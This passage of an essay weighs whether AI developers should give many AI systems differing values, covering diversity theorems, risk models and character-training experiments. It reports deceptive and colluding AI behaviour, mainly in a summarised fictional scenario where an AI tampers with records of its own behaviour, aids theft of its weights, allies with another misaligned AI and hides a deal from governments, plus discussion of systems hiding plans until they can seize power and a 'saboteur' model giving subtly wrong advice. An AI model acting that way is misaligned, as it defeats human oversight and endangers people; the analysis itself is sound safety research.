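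She also objected that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring people, because it requires unlimited clones of each applicant. With six equally likely kinds of searcher, a random team of 50 will include every kind more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But the team it is compared with would be the best 50 out of perhaps 10,000 searchers, all drawn from the same six kinds. No employer has that many applicants to choose from, but an AI developer can easily make that many copies, so in this respect the theorem fits software better than people.

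Another of the theorem's assumptions fits AI less well. It treats any number of copies working together as equivalent to one, which Thompson calls "a strikingly restrictive and artificial condition" because it rules out dividing the work intelligently. Ten copies of an assistant can each read a different part of a file, and random sampling may lead them to try different ideas.

Thompson argued that the simulation demonstrated the value of randomness rather than diversity. Hong and Page had measured diversity by counting the positions in which two searchers' lists differ. When Thompson repeated the simulation with the most diverse teams possible by this measure, those teams did worse than the median random team.

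The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in a 2019 paper whose title, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, states his conclusion. The lists that Thompson printed from her own simulation support that conclusion. Her ten best searchers used only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths between them, while her ten random searchers used 19. A team gets stuck only where none of its steps leads to a higher value. If it has s different steps, that point is the highest of s + 1 random values, which on average is

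100 · (s + 1) / (s + 2).

This gives about 92 for 10 steps and 95 for 19, close to the simulated results. These estimates are slightly low because searches end more often at the higher peaks. The random team apparently did better because its members could take more kinds of step, which is a difference in method.

The original measure of diversity doesn't capture this. It gives the lists (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) the highest possible score, although searchers with these lists get stuck at the same points. Ten searchers could all differ as much as possible by that measure and still use only ten different step lengths in total. This may explain why Thompson's most "diverse" teams did poorly.

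Hong and Page have not clearly won the dispute. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but grants that her discussion of randomisation has considerable value. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models are not reliable evidence of when it does. For AI systems, the theorem shows that copying the best individual can be a mistake, but not how often it is.

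### Teams of AI systems

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) apply this research to AI, arguing that scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from varied teams of AI systems than from one extremely capable model. Different systems would explore more possible solutions, and some could pursue risky ideas while others checked the evidence. A varied team would also be slower to settle on a wrong answer. For decades, most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid. The correct explanation, a bacterial infection, survived because a few dissenters kept working on it.

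Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make AI systems differ. The simplest is random sampling, which can get one copy past a point where another gets stuck. Prompts can also give copies different perspectives, such as those of an economist and a political theorist. The deepest differences come from different training data or architectures. Variants of one base model can differ at this level only in their post-training data.

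Singer and Garzino Demo expect prompts to produce "radically different cognitive stances", but they also warn that a model asked to criticise its own reasoning will tend to overlook whatever its training data left out. These claims are compatible, since the economist and the theorist may notice different features of a crisis and still share a factual error. Persona collapse is a reason to be more cautious about how far the stances would differ. Singer and Garzino Demo rely on formal models and the history of science, and offer no experiment of their own with AI teams.

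### From methods to values

All these arguments concern ways of solving problems. Every searcher in Hong and Page's model has the same function V, so each recognises the others' improvements and builds on them. Systems with different values have different functions. The law firm's assistant might delete a paragraph about the valve from a report, and the laboratory's assistant might put it back. Each edit improves the report by that assistant's own standard, so the two could keep reversing each other's changes indefinitely.

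The theorem therefore doesn't count against copying the best values. A developer could fully accept it and still give the same values to many systems that approach problems differently. Those systems would share a standard for good results but get stuck at different points while working towards them.

Some of the benefit might still carry over to values, because a system's values affect what it examines. An assistant that puts public safety first may study pressure readings that the publicity agency's assistant would skip. Michelini and Osorio (2025) modelled something close to this in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, using simulated scientists who judge the same work by different standards.

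In the model, a research approach is a series of N choices, each between two options. A scientist scores an approach by averaging the scores she gives its N choices, and each of those scores may depend on K other choices. Each score has probability d of being one that the scientists disagree about. If d is zero, they all have the same standards. The scientists change one choice at a time, keep any improvement and learn from each other.

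The communities whose members had different standards benefited greatly when members shared every approach they had explored, including those they thought were poor, because an approach that one scientist rejects may suit another. Under certain conditions, scientists in moderately diverse communities were more satisfied with their approaches than they would have been in a community with uniform standards.

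This is better evidence for diverse values than Hong and Page's theorem, but the model scores each scientist's approach by that scientist's own standards. Michelini and Osorio have legitimate scientific standards in mind, but a group of swindlers with varied tastes could also score highly. Each scientist can also keep a different approach, whereas the manufacturer sends only one report to the regulator. The model shows how agents with different values can help each other, but not whose values should decide a conflict.

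### How many sets of values?

*The value of moral diversity*, by the research group Forethought, addresses that question more directly. It supposes that advances in AI have concentrated power and asks how many powerholders would lead to the best future, assuming that any two of them differ about as much as two randomly chosen living people. Its simple models suggest between 10,000 and a million. Forethought warns that these numbers depend heavily on guesses and thinks the true optimum is probably higher, because the models leave out other reasons to oppose concentrated power.

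The main model has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" have the right values and want to use most of the universe's resources to realise them. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. "Easygoers", who are far more common, care mostly about what happens nearby and leave distant galaxies to the others. If B bodhisattvas and R rivals divide those galaxies equally, the share of possible value that the future achieves is

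B / (R + B).

If each powerholder has a probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival, the expected share with N powerholders works out as

E = [p / (p + q)] · [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

The second factor is the chance that at least one powerholder of either type exists. Adding powerholders raises this chance towards 1. Once it is close to 1, adding more makes the outcome less variable but no better on average. Forethought's estimates of p range from one in four to one in a million.

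Another version adds "destroyers", any one of whom could reduce the value of the future to zero. If their rate is r, the chance of having none is (1 − r)^N. The table multiplies E by this factor. It uses Forethought's illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000 for both bodhisattvas and rivals, and a rate of 1 in a million for destroyers, which is within Forethought's guessed range.

| Powerholders | Expected share without destroyers | With destroyers |
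|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

With Forethought's whole range of rates, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, adding more powerholders stops being beneficial once there are about 10,000 of them. But Forethought thinks it unlikely that one actor could do so much damage.

A separate model covers goods that everyone values a little. Suppose each powerholder values a unit spent on a private project at 1 and a unit spent on a shared good at m, which is less than 1. Acting alone, each would choose the private project. If all N agree to spend one unit on the shared good, each gives up 1 and gains Nm, so everyone benefits if N is greater than 1/m. Forethought thinks m could be as low as one in a million, in which case the agreement would need more than a million participants.

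Powerholders might also improve each other's values through argument. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, because a lone ruler may hear only from people who are afraid to disagree. People with rare values could also argue for an insight that everyone else has missed, and Forethought expects adding powerholders to keep helping in this way until there are about 10,000.

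These models are about people with resources to trade, while the heater assistants only work for others. Even if the models serve only as an analogy, most of their results require values that formed independently. N is the number of separate chances of finding someone with the right values, so a million copies of one system count as one. Siblings count as more than one, but nobody knows how many more. Forethought points out a similar problem with its own assumption, which is that a small group that seizes power would probably have much more similar backgrounds than randomly chosen people.

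A developer could also aim for the right values deliberately instead of hoping that one of many systems will have them. That would make independent chances of finding those values unnecessary, but only if the developer already knew which values were right.

The benefit of argument depends less on independence. Models built from the same base that endorse opposing moral theories could criticise each other's reasoning, and a prompted copy could argue for a value that few people hold. Forethought expects that some powerholders would have AI systems work out the strongest version of every known set of values, which would reduce the need for people to champion them.

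## When does a mixture of values protect, and when does it endanger?

The recommendations from Forethought's models depended on whether a single bad powerholder could ruin everything. Similarly, whether a mixture of values makes a population of AI systems safer depends on how many systems with bad values it takes to cause a disaster. Adding value profiles makes it less likely that most systems have bad values, but more likely that at least one does.

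The five heater assistants face both kinds of danger. The faulty valve stays hidden only if all five keep silent, so one assistant with sound values is enough to expose it. But if the evidence against the manufacturer is forged, one assistant can ruin an innocent firm by sending the story to a newspaper, even if the other four hold back.

### Five profiles, each with a 10 per cent risk

Suppose, purely for illustration, that any profile a developer might choose has a 10 per cent chance of being badly wrong. If every system has the same profile, they are all wrong with a probability of 10 per cent, and otherwise none is. Now suppose that the developer uses five profiles in equal shares and that their errors are independent. The probability that exactly k of them are wrong is

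C(5, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(5−k),

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to pick k profiles out of five. Adding the results for three, four and five gives 0.86 per cent, the chance that a majority is wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent.

The figures from the heater example apply again to variants of one base model. If half of each profile's 10 per cent error rate comes from a flaw in the base model that makes all five wrong at once, each profile is wrong independently about 5.3 per cent of the time in the remaining cases. The probability that a majority is wrong is then 5.1 per cent, and the probability that at least one profile is wrong is 27.5 per cent.

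| Bad profiles needed for a disaster | One profile everywhere | Five independent profiles | Five profiles on a base that may be flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 41% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| 3 (a majority) | 10% | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.001% | 5.0% |

If one bad profile is enough to cause a disaster, the independent mixture is about four times as dangerous as a single profile. The mixture is slightly safer than a single profile if a disaster requires two bad profiles, and much safer if it requires three or more.

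Every column has the same average number of bad profiles, 0.5 out of five. Mixing changes only how often bad profiles occur together. If harm is proportional to the share of bad systems, mixing does not change the expected harm. If harm grows with the square of that share, so that a small minority does little damage, five independent profiles cut the expected harm from 10 to 2.8 per cent of the worst case. If harm grows with the square root, so that even a few bad systems do a lot of damage, five independent profiles double the expected harm to 20 per cent.

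Adding fine-tunes cannot push the chance of a bad majority below 5 per cent, because that is the chance that the base model is flawed. With 20 fine-tunes instead of five, the chance of a bad majority is still 5.0 per cent, but the chance that at least one is bad rises to 68 per cent. After the first few, more fine-tunes add almost no protection against a bad majority and increase the risk from single bad systems.

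Adding a second base model doesn't necessarily help either. If three of the five profiles use one base and two use another, a flaw in the first base still spoils a majority. Even if the flaws in the two bases are independent, the chance of a bad majority is 5.8 per cent, slightly higher than with a single base, because a flaw in the second base can now combine with one bad fine-tune of the first. Three bases, split two, two and one, would reduce the chance to 2.3 per cent. But separate models often make the same mistakes, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

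### Hubinger's case for expecting uniformity

In his 2020 post, Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems would probably be very similar. Training the first one would cost far more than running it, so its developer could afford to run many copies. Most other organisations would find it cheaper to license that system than to train their own. Those determined to compete would imitate a method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. Developers would also use the first system to help build the next, often by training it further. More reckless groups would eventually build advanced systems too, but by then those systems would be too weak compared with everyone else's to threaten humanity.

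Hubinger mainly considered whether the systems would be aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what people intend. He argued that if they are nearly alike, they will probably all be aligned to about the same degree. They will also coordinate easily, because they have much the same structure and perhaps the same weights. The first advanced system would matter a great deal, since its successors would probably be aligned or misaligned in the same way. In the worked example, this puts almost the entire 10 per cent into the common cause. A mixture would then neither protect nor endanger anyone, and only a better base could reduce the risk.

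Commenters on the post disputed how much the systems would have in common. One expected developers to share algorithms but fine-tune on different data, and thought that alignment would depend heavily on this data. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. He argued that once a model is general enough to do every task its developers want, further training or a clever prompt mainly determines which task it does, and if it has the wrong goal, it will keep that goal. The first commenter also expected most systems to be similarly aligned, but only because people would work to make them so.

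Another commenter thought fine-tuning could turn a system into more or less a different model, and expected someone to train a second system from scratch, whatever the cost, once the first had proved feasible. Hubinger expected fine-tuning to preserve most of a model's misaligned goals. A third commenter suggested that competitors might copy a system's abilities but skimp on the safety work. Hubinger answered that anyone building such a system would care about alignment, and that copying a proven method would be the cautious way to achieve it.

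Later experiments support the critics on what fine-tuning can do. A few thousand examples of insecure code made an assistant partly misaligned, and models trained from the same base on different constitutions endorsed opposing moral theories. But Hubinger was predicting what developers would choose to do, and few would deliberately train a finished assistant on harmful code. He also expected misaligned systems to have similar goals even if none was copied from another, because the same training process would favour the same simple substitutes for what people want. This has some support from the finding that different kinds of bad training push a model towards much the same reckless character.

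Hubinger's claim about easy coordination is less secure. One critic pointed out that people are also built alike yet fail to cooperate, and that even identical systems will conflict if each wants something for itself. Two copies working for opposite sides in a lawsuit, for example, have opposing assignments despite sharing the same weights. Hubinger accepted that systems would want things for themselves, at least when they served people who did. He still expected them to be much more alike than people are. He also thought that humans with aligned systems would rarely have to bargain with misaligned ones, because the two kinds were unlikely to exist at the same time.

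Uniform values might also mean fewer warnings. A deceptive system that expects a rival with different goals to replace it has a reason to act before it is strong enough to succeed, and its failure would alert people to the danger. Systems that share a goal don't have this reason to act early, so they can all wait. One commenter compared them to a mutinous crew that hides its plans until it can take the ship.

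The critic who had stressed fine-tuning data expected most warnings to come in other ways, for instance when a system was too incompetent to hide its deception or a researcher exposed it. Assuming that AI abilities grew gradually and nobody had solved the problem by then, this critic put the chance of a warning that did major damage at 60 per cent, and the chance of a failed attempt to take over the world at 20 per cent. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that a nearly uniform group can reveal its faults early, though they were apparently not trying to seize power.

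### Systems that check each other

Even if one bad system can cause a disaster, a mixture can be the safer choice if the sound systems usually stop the bad one. Let s be the probability that they do. With five independent profiles, and ignoring the tiny chance that all five are bad, the probability of a disaster is

1 − [1 − 0.1(1 − s)]⁵.

This risk equals 10 per cent, the same as with a single profile, when s is about 0.79. The sound systems therefore have to stop a bad one about four times in five to make up for the greater chance of having one. If half the risk comes from the base model, the required rate is almost the same, but a 5 per cent risk remains even with perfect checking, because when the base model is flawed there is no sound system to do the checking.

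Different values can make a system more willing to report another, but the people in charge also have to believe the report. In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the US government suspects that an AI called Agent-4 is working against its developers, so it orders Agent-4 and a rival company's AI, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has already tampered with the records of its own behaviour, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's. The results leave human scientists unsure which AI to trust. The president eventually orders Agent-4 shut down as "more likely than not" misaligned, but by then Chinese hackers have stolen a copy of it with its help.

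The difference in values was still useful, since a second copy of Agent-4 would presumably have cleared the first. The laboratory's assistant in the heater example would have an easier task, because it could point to a pressure curve that an engineer can check, while another system's motives are much harder to check.

### Bargains and alliances

Systems with different values can also benefit from cooperating against people. In the scenario, the stolen copy of Agent-4 reaches Deep-1, a Chinese AI that is also misaligned. They want different things, but they join forces because each would probably end up powerless against the United States alone. The alliance lasts because neither can seize power without the other. Deep-1 is a fine-tune of an earlier model that China stole from Agent-4's developer, but the two ally because of their shared interest, not their common origin.

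The allies gain influence over weapons in several countries and help bring the world close to war. They then offer Elara-3 a deal in which Deep-1's successor gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps Earth and the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The White House agrees, but Agent-4 and Deep-1's successor never tell the governments that rely on them about the deal.

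A simple formula helps to explain such an unequal division. If a side would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost it c, measured as a share of the prize, it should accept any deal that gives it at least

p − c.

At one point the two misaligned systems estimate that they have a 10 per cent chance of taking over. If Elara-3 would win in all other cases, its chance of winning, p, is 0.9, so accepting a quarter of space makes sense only if it considers the war at least as bad as losing 0.65 of the prize. It could well consider the war that bad, because it cares about the people who would die and dislikes gambling with humanity's future. Its opponents don't share those concerns, so they can demand more. The more humane side may have to concede more than its strength would suggest.

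Much smaller bargains could also leave people worse off. The law firm's assistant and the laboratory's assistant might agree to mention the valve only in a technical appendix. Each would achieve part of its goal, but the heaters' owners, whom neither assistant represents, would still be in danger.

The scenario shows only that such events are conceivable. Its main author writes that the final deal could just as plausibly have collapsed, and that he chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to work out. The scenario also involves systems from competing companies and countries, whereas one developer's variants would have less opportunity to fight because that developer could switch them all off. AI Futures Project is uncertain about the overall effect of greater variety, because variety makes both aligned and misaligned systems more likely to exist.

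### Can a good majority restrain a bad minority?

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that humanity could survive even a superintelligent AI with bad aims, as long as enough others have good ones. According to the essay, the damage a bad actor can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. It compares such an AI to North Korea, whose dozens of nuclear bombs might have let it rule the world two centuries ago, but which stronger states contain today. The essay treats intelligence roughly as an amount of computing power, divided among attack, defence and ordinary business.

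This idea can be connected to the five profiles. Let a be the damage that one unit of computing power can do in attack, and d the damage that one unit can prevent in defence. If k of five equally powerful groups attack and all the others defend, the defence holds as long as

k · a < (5 − k) · d, or a/d < (5 − k)/k.

The defenders can contain one bad group if a/d is below 4, two if it is below 1.5, and three if it is below about 0.67. If attack and defence are equally effective, a disaster therefore requires a majority of the groups to be bad, and a mixture offers good protection. If attack is more than four times as effective as defence, one bad group is enough to cause a disaster, so a mixture increases the risk.

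*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* gives reasons to expect the balance between attackers and defenders to be manageable. One very large attack is harder to carry out than many small ones that kill the same number of people. In many past attacks, more intelligence would have helped the defenders most. The essay also predicts that if good systems are dominant, they will discover dangerous technologies first and have time to prepare. But it notes that intelligence may not strengthen attackers and defenders equally, so the safe ratio between them could change.

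AI Futures Project lists advantages for both aligned and misaligned systems. An aligned system that tries to prove it is aligned is telling the truth, and people will help it if they can recognise it as aligned. In the scenario, Elara-3 overtakes its rivals because the US government gives it most of the computing power of Agent-4's developer. But a misaligned system can choose whichever field makes attack easiest, from hacking to biological weapons. It can also break laws and act at once, while an aligned system has to ask for permission first.

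A good majority might also use most of its computing power for other work. If the four sound groups use a tenth of theirs for defence and the bad one uses all of its for attack, the attackers have two and a half times as much computing power as the defenders, although they are only a fifth of the population.

An experiment with copies of GPT-4o suggests that the tolerable number of bad members depends on what is wrong with them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, simulated a community of 25 residents. Prompts made them emphasise or disregard one of ten basic human values. Each day, the residents chose which of three factories to work in and divided its output equally with the others there. A factory with n workers ran at a fraction

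1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

of its capacity, so it needed a good number of workers to be productive. The factories could together produce at most 25 units a day, and each resident consumed about one. By the formula, residents who spread out evenly would produce only about 17 units, so they had to organise themselves better or some would eventually run out and leave the simulation. They could also send messages, give resources away, merge or attack each other.

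The population quickly collapsed when the prompts removed either benevolence or security from every resident, and it stayed low when every resident emphasised power. Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of residents with a given value in steps of 25 percentage points. The average population changed abruptly once about a quarter of the residents lacked benevolence, so a three-to-one majority of benevolent residents did not prevent the change. With residents who emphasised power, the abrupt change came only when they made up about three quarters of the community.

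Prompted values clearly affected what these copies did as well as what they said, although only in a simple game. The exact tipping points are uncertain because the steps were so large. An economy with so little to spare probably magnifies the effects of selfishness. All 25 residents in every run shared any flaw in GPT-4o.

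## Could a developer build diverse values on one base model?

*A Thousand AI Constitutions*, from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes that each leading laboratory train many kinds of AI on many constitutions. The abstract lists the paper's four arguments without developing them and does not mention whether the AIs would share a base model.

That question matters more for some of the arguments than for others. Diversification reduces risk only if the AIs' failures do not coincide, so a flaw in a common base would limit the benefit. Political legitimacy presumably means that people with different moral outlooks could each find an AI that reflects theirs, and a shared base would hardly prevent that if the training worked. "Emergent value" may refer to what AIs with different outlooks achieve together, for example by criticising each other's reasoning, which fine-tunes of one base could already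 do to some extent. Avoiding lock-in requires alternatives that people can still switch to, and fine-tunes of one base could supply any outlook that somebody had thought to write down.

### From a constitution to a character

A laboratory that followed this advice would have to write the constitutions, turn each into training data, train a model on the data and check that the differences last. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's constitution, said in a talk at Yale Law School that Claude does much of the work of turning the document into training data. In practice, "ethical" in the constitution therefore means what Claude takes it to mean while producing the data. If one model interpreted a thousand constitutions, the resulting AIs might all learn the same misreading of a word like "harm".

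Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways for a model to follow a constitution. It can treat the document as law and check its actions against the text, or it can acquire the values in the text and act on them directly, as Anthropic intends for Claude. The first approach would make variety very easy to produce, because a developer could train one model to obey whatever document it is given and then give each copy a different one. But every copy would then have the same underlying value, obedience to a text, and anyone who could alter a copy's text could change how it behaves. The second approach requires separate training for each constitution.

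Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published a method for the second approach in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained 11 characters on each of three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). Eight differ mainly in manner, such as the sarcastic, poetic and remorseful characters. The other three directly concern values. One puts the flourishing of humanity above all else, one loves all living beings, and one is a saboteur that hides harmful advice behind a helpful tone. All three models had already been through ordinary post-training, so the 11 Llama characters share that post-training as well as their base model.

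Each constitution was a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the list and answered a set of requests in character. The smaller model being trained answered the same requests without the list. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train the smaller model to prefer the larger model's answers over its own.

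In the next stage, the partly trained model generated 10,000 answers to prompts that asked it to reflect on its character, for instance by writing a biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts was meant to teach it details of the character that the constitution had left out.

To measure the result, the team gave each model two traits at a time, from a list of about 150, and told it to adopt one without revealing which. GLM 4.5 Air judged from the answer which trait the model had chosen. From 25,000 such choices the researchers calculated Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which a lead of D points corresponds to winning with probability

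1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

After training, the scores were much more spread out, so the models had stronger preferences. They also avoided traits opposed to their constitutions, even though the constitutions described only desired behaviour. The flourishing and loving characters both became less arrogant. The flourishing one also became more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic, while the loving one became gentler.

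The starting model had surprisingly little influence on these preferences. The average rank correlation between the three models' trait scores rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. That is encouraging for a developer who wants to change a model's manner, but it also means companies with different base models could end up with nearly the same character by using similar constitutions. Part of the convergence may come from GLM 4.5 Air, which taught and judged all three models.

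### Did the characters last?

Maiya and colleagues tried to make the models drop their characters by telling them to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. They then tested whether a separate program could recognise the character from the answer. Characters created by a system prompt often reverted to the ordinary helpful assistant. Characters created by directly shifting the models' activations held up better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained characters were the most robust on average.

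In a second test, the original assistant wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model had to continue after the user asked it to say more. The program's recognition score, which is 1 if it identifies every character correctly, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without training on self-written texts, the scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.84.

These results are good evidence that the characters are stable, which is the first test of genuine diversity, but much weaker evidence that they have different priorities. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic versions of Llama all refused, each in its own tone. Maiya and colleagues say that the training changes manner more than content. Five heater assistants trained this way might all conceal the valve, even if each had a distinct and very stable style.

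The saboteur is an exception. Its constitution called for misleading advice, and in the Llama version its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67 to 54 per cent, probably because it had learned to give subtly wrong answers. The loving and flourishing characters lost at most a few points. The method can therefore change what a model does as well as how it sounds, if the constitution prescribes different conduct. A developer who wanted diverse values would need to write constitutions that recommend different actions in the same case, test the models on long tasks with tools, and repeat those tests after each later round of training.

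### What the developer could vary

A constitution acts on a model through its post-training data, but a developer could vary other things too.

| What differs | Extra cost | Difference to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | almost none | depends on the wording and disappears with the prompt |
| Random seed in post-training | another post-training run | unplanned and probably small; effect on values unknown |
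| Post-training data | a constitution, new data and a post-training run | manner, stated principles and where a model gives way; many inherited errors remain |
| Data late in pretraining | more pretraining, then all the post-training again | how well refusals survive later training; mixed evidence on values |
| Random seed in pretraining | a full pretraining run | different weaknesses to jailbreaks; effect on values unknown |
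| Whole base model | a full pretraining run, plus new data or a new design | probably the deepest, though separate models still share many errors |

The models in the last two rows would no longer be variants of one base. A developer who can afford only one base should probably put most of the effort into post-training data, because the four-constitution experiment shows that a small dataset can change the principles a model endorses. A developer with more money may get better value from repeating pretraining with a new seed than from designing a new model, because a new seed gave nearly as much variety in the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues.

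There is also a cheaper compromise. A developer could pretrain one model part of the way, then continue it separately on different data. If n models share a fraction f of their pretraining, the total cost is

f + n(1 − f)

full runs. Three models that share the first half cost two runs instead of three, and three that share the first 90 per cent cost only 1.2. But directions for traits such as malice can form very early in pretraining, so models that separate later would start with the same early versions of them. Nobody has measured how the independence of their failures depends on f.

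*AI Safety Requires Pluralism Not a Single Moral Operating System*, an article in Tech Policy Press, proposes that general-purpose AIs develop different moral temperaments "from model to model and instance to instance" through feedback from trainers and users, within firm legal limits. To make copies of one model differ in this way, the developer would have to train each instance further or rely on its stored notes.

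### Pressures towards uniformity

Even if the training succeeds, customers may not keep using all the variants. Suppose two variants start with equal shares of the market, and the odds of a customer using the better-rated one rise by 20 per cent each quarter. After three years, that variant has 90 per cent of the market. When models do the rating, they add a bias, since a model tends to rate its own text higher than other text.

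The market might preserve some variety if customers want different things. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared how 23 frontier models and 1,649 people in the United States prioritised safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. People's priorities covered all five, and the largest group was less than a third of the total. Offering just two hypothetical profiles, one favouring honesty and the other autonomy, would reduce average regret (how poorly the best available option suits each person) by 47 per cent compared with offering all 23 models.

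A wide choice of value profiles may satisfy users without protecting anyone else. The heater manufacturer would welcome the choice, because it could pick the profile most likely to keep quiet and require all five firms to use it. Diversity works as a check only if the people being checked can't choose the assistant that checks them. A regulator might, for instance, assign the auditor's assistant at random from an approved list.

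Variants also become more alike when developers train them on the output of the same models. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama models on answers to a set of general questions. They varied whether one model, several models or people had written the answers. They then measured how predictable the new outputs were to the original model, using perplexity,

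exp(−(1/T) Σ_t ln p_t),

where T is the number of words and p_t is the probability that the model gave to the t-th word. A perplexity of 1 means that it predicted every word with certainty.

| Who wrote the training answers | Perplexity of the 8-billion-weight model's output |
|---|---|
| nobody (no fine-tuning) | 1.30 |
| the model itself | 1.26 |
| four different models | 1.38 |
| people | 2.68 |

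Using several models prevented the narrowing, but human answers had a far greater effect. Schaffelder and Gatt measured variety of wording, which may not reflect variety of values, because a model can express the same priorities in many ways. Subliminal learning is a reason to expect values to converge too, particularly among models built on the same base. A developer could reduce both risks by recording which model wrote each training example and not training one variant on another's output.

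The people who write the constitutions are another source of uniformity. Carlsmith says that very few people write them at present and that decisions at Anthropic follow a fairly informal process. Lawfare notes that no independent body settles disputes over what the documents mean. If the same team wrote a thousand constitutions, the documents would probably differ only on questions the team's members already disagreed about, and all of them would contain the members' shared assumptions.

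Letting outsiders help choose a model's principles can change how it behaves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a model trained on principles collected from the public. It showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model trained on a developer's principles, and performed equally well on language and mathematics. The two models also responded differently to contentious topics. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, an article in Tech Policy Press, proposes a council of 100 representative citizens who would study AI for three months and then select three constitutions from those submitted by laboratories, research bodies and the public. Because the council would only select constitutions, their variety would depend on who submitted them.

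Having AI systems write the constitutions would be quicker, but it has the same weakness. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), models drafted 40 constitutions totalling 627 clauses. The drafts shared a core similar to that of human constitutions, but each model family emphasised particular themes. DeepSeek's models, for example, wrote a great deal about "existential integrity". A developer who used a single family for all the drafting would spread that family's preferences to every variant.

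### The case for experimenting

Carlsmith says that laboratories choose their models' values quickly and on little evidence, and that nobody understands well how a given document and training method combine to produce a character. Partly for this reason, he would like other companies to try different approaches. He also thinks that AIs should not all have the same values, "even if they're good", because diversity brings different perspectives and makes their failures less correlated. Values trained into a model's character affect all its instances at once, unlike goals from users' instructions, which vary from task to task.

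His hopes rest mainly on competition between companies, but he counts only three or four at the frontier and considers that too few. This is a reason for each company to make several kinds of AI. A shared base would even be an advantage for research. If two models built on it differ only in their constitutions, researchers can trace differences in behaviour to those documents much more easily than they could with Claude and GPT, which also differ in pretraining and training methods.

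Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Neurodivergence as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* that full alignment is mathematically impossible, because theorems by Gödel and Turing imply that nobody can completely predict or control a system capable of general computation. They therefore recommend "agentic neurodivergence", a population of competing AIs whose goals overlap only partly or not at all, so that no single system dominates and some can help people against the others.

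The premise is too weak to support the conclusion. No method can predict what every possible program will do, but people can still prove that many particular programs behave as intended. The safety argument is also incomplete. Independent agents become less likely to all turn harmful together as their number grows, but this protects people only if the other agents can contain a single harmful one. Agents built on one base model also would not be independent.

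Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested the idea by having models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, debate ten questions, such as whether to ban factory farming, while a person or another model tried to change their opinions. They report that open models were more diverse and that safeguards in commercial models seem to limit how far opinions can shift. Even a wide range of opinions in a debate is poor evidence that one agent could stop another from causing harm.

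### Should a developer release values it thinks are worse?

A developer that prefers one constitution will find it hard to justify selling assistants trained on others. If it believes that an assistant should put public safety first but also sells one that puts confidentiality first, the owner of a leaking heater could reasonably ask why the company released a product that it expected to behave worse. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the more basic problem that making many different AIs helps only if people know how to make at least some of them good.

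A developer could vary values only within limits. It might be unsure whether candour or discretion should come first in ordinary work, but sure that no assistant should help build a biological weapon. *From Application-Layer Simulation to Native Meta-Architecture* (2026) argues that uniform values are sufficient for safety but not necessary. AIs could develop differently if they all had fixed ethical minimums, people could inspect and reverse every change, and high-risk actions required approval. The paper concedes that this takes more monitoring than a uniform population does. A thousand variants would need a thousand sets of safety tests, and any of the 499,500 pairs might interact badly. The variants would also have no diversity on the matters covered by the shared minimums, so a mistake there would affect all of them.

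A developer could also keep the less favoured variants away from customers and use them only to review the main assistant's work. Suppose the main assistant fails seriously with probability p, the reviewer catches a share s of those failures, and it raises a false alarm in a share f of the other cases. If a failure costs H and a false alarm costs C, the reviewer is worth having when

p · s · H > (1 − p) · f · C,

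leaving aside the cost of running it. If the main assistant fails once in a thousand cases and the reviewer catches half of those failures but raises false alarms 5 per cent of the time, a failure has to cost about 100 times as much as a false alarm. That is easily true when the failure is a concealed gas leak and the false alarm costs an engineer an hour. An identical copy would catch very few of the failures, and a sibling with many of the same inherited errors might catch only a tenth, in which case the failure would have to cost about 500 times as much.
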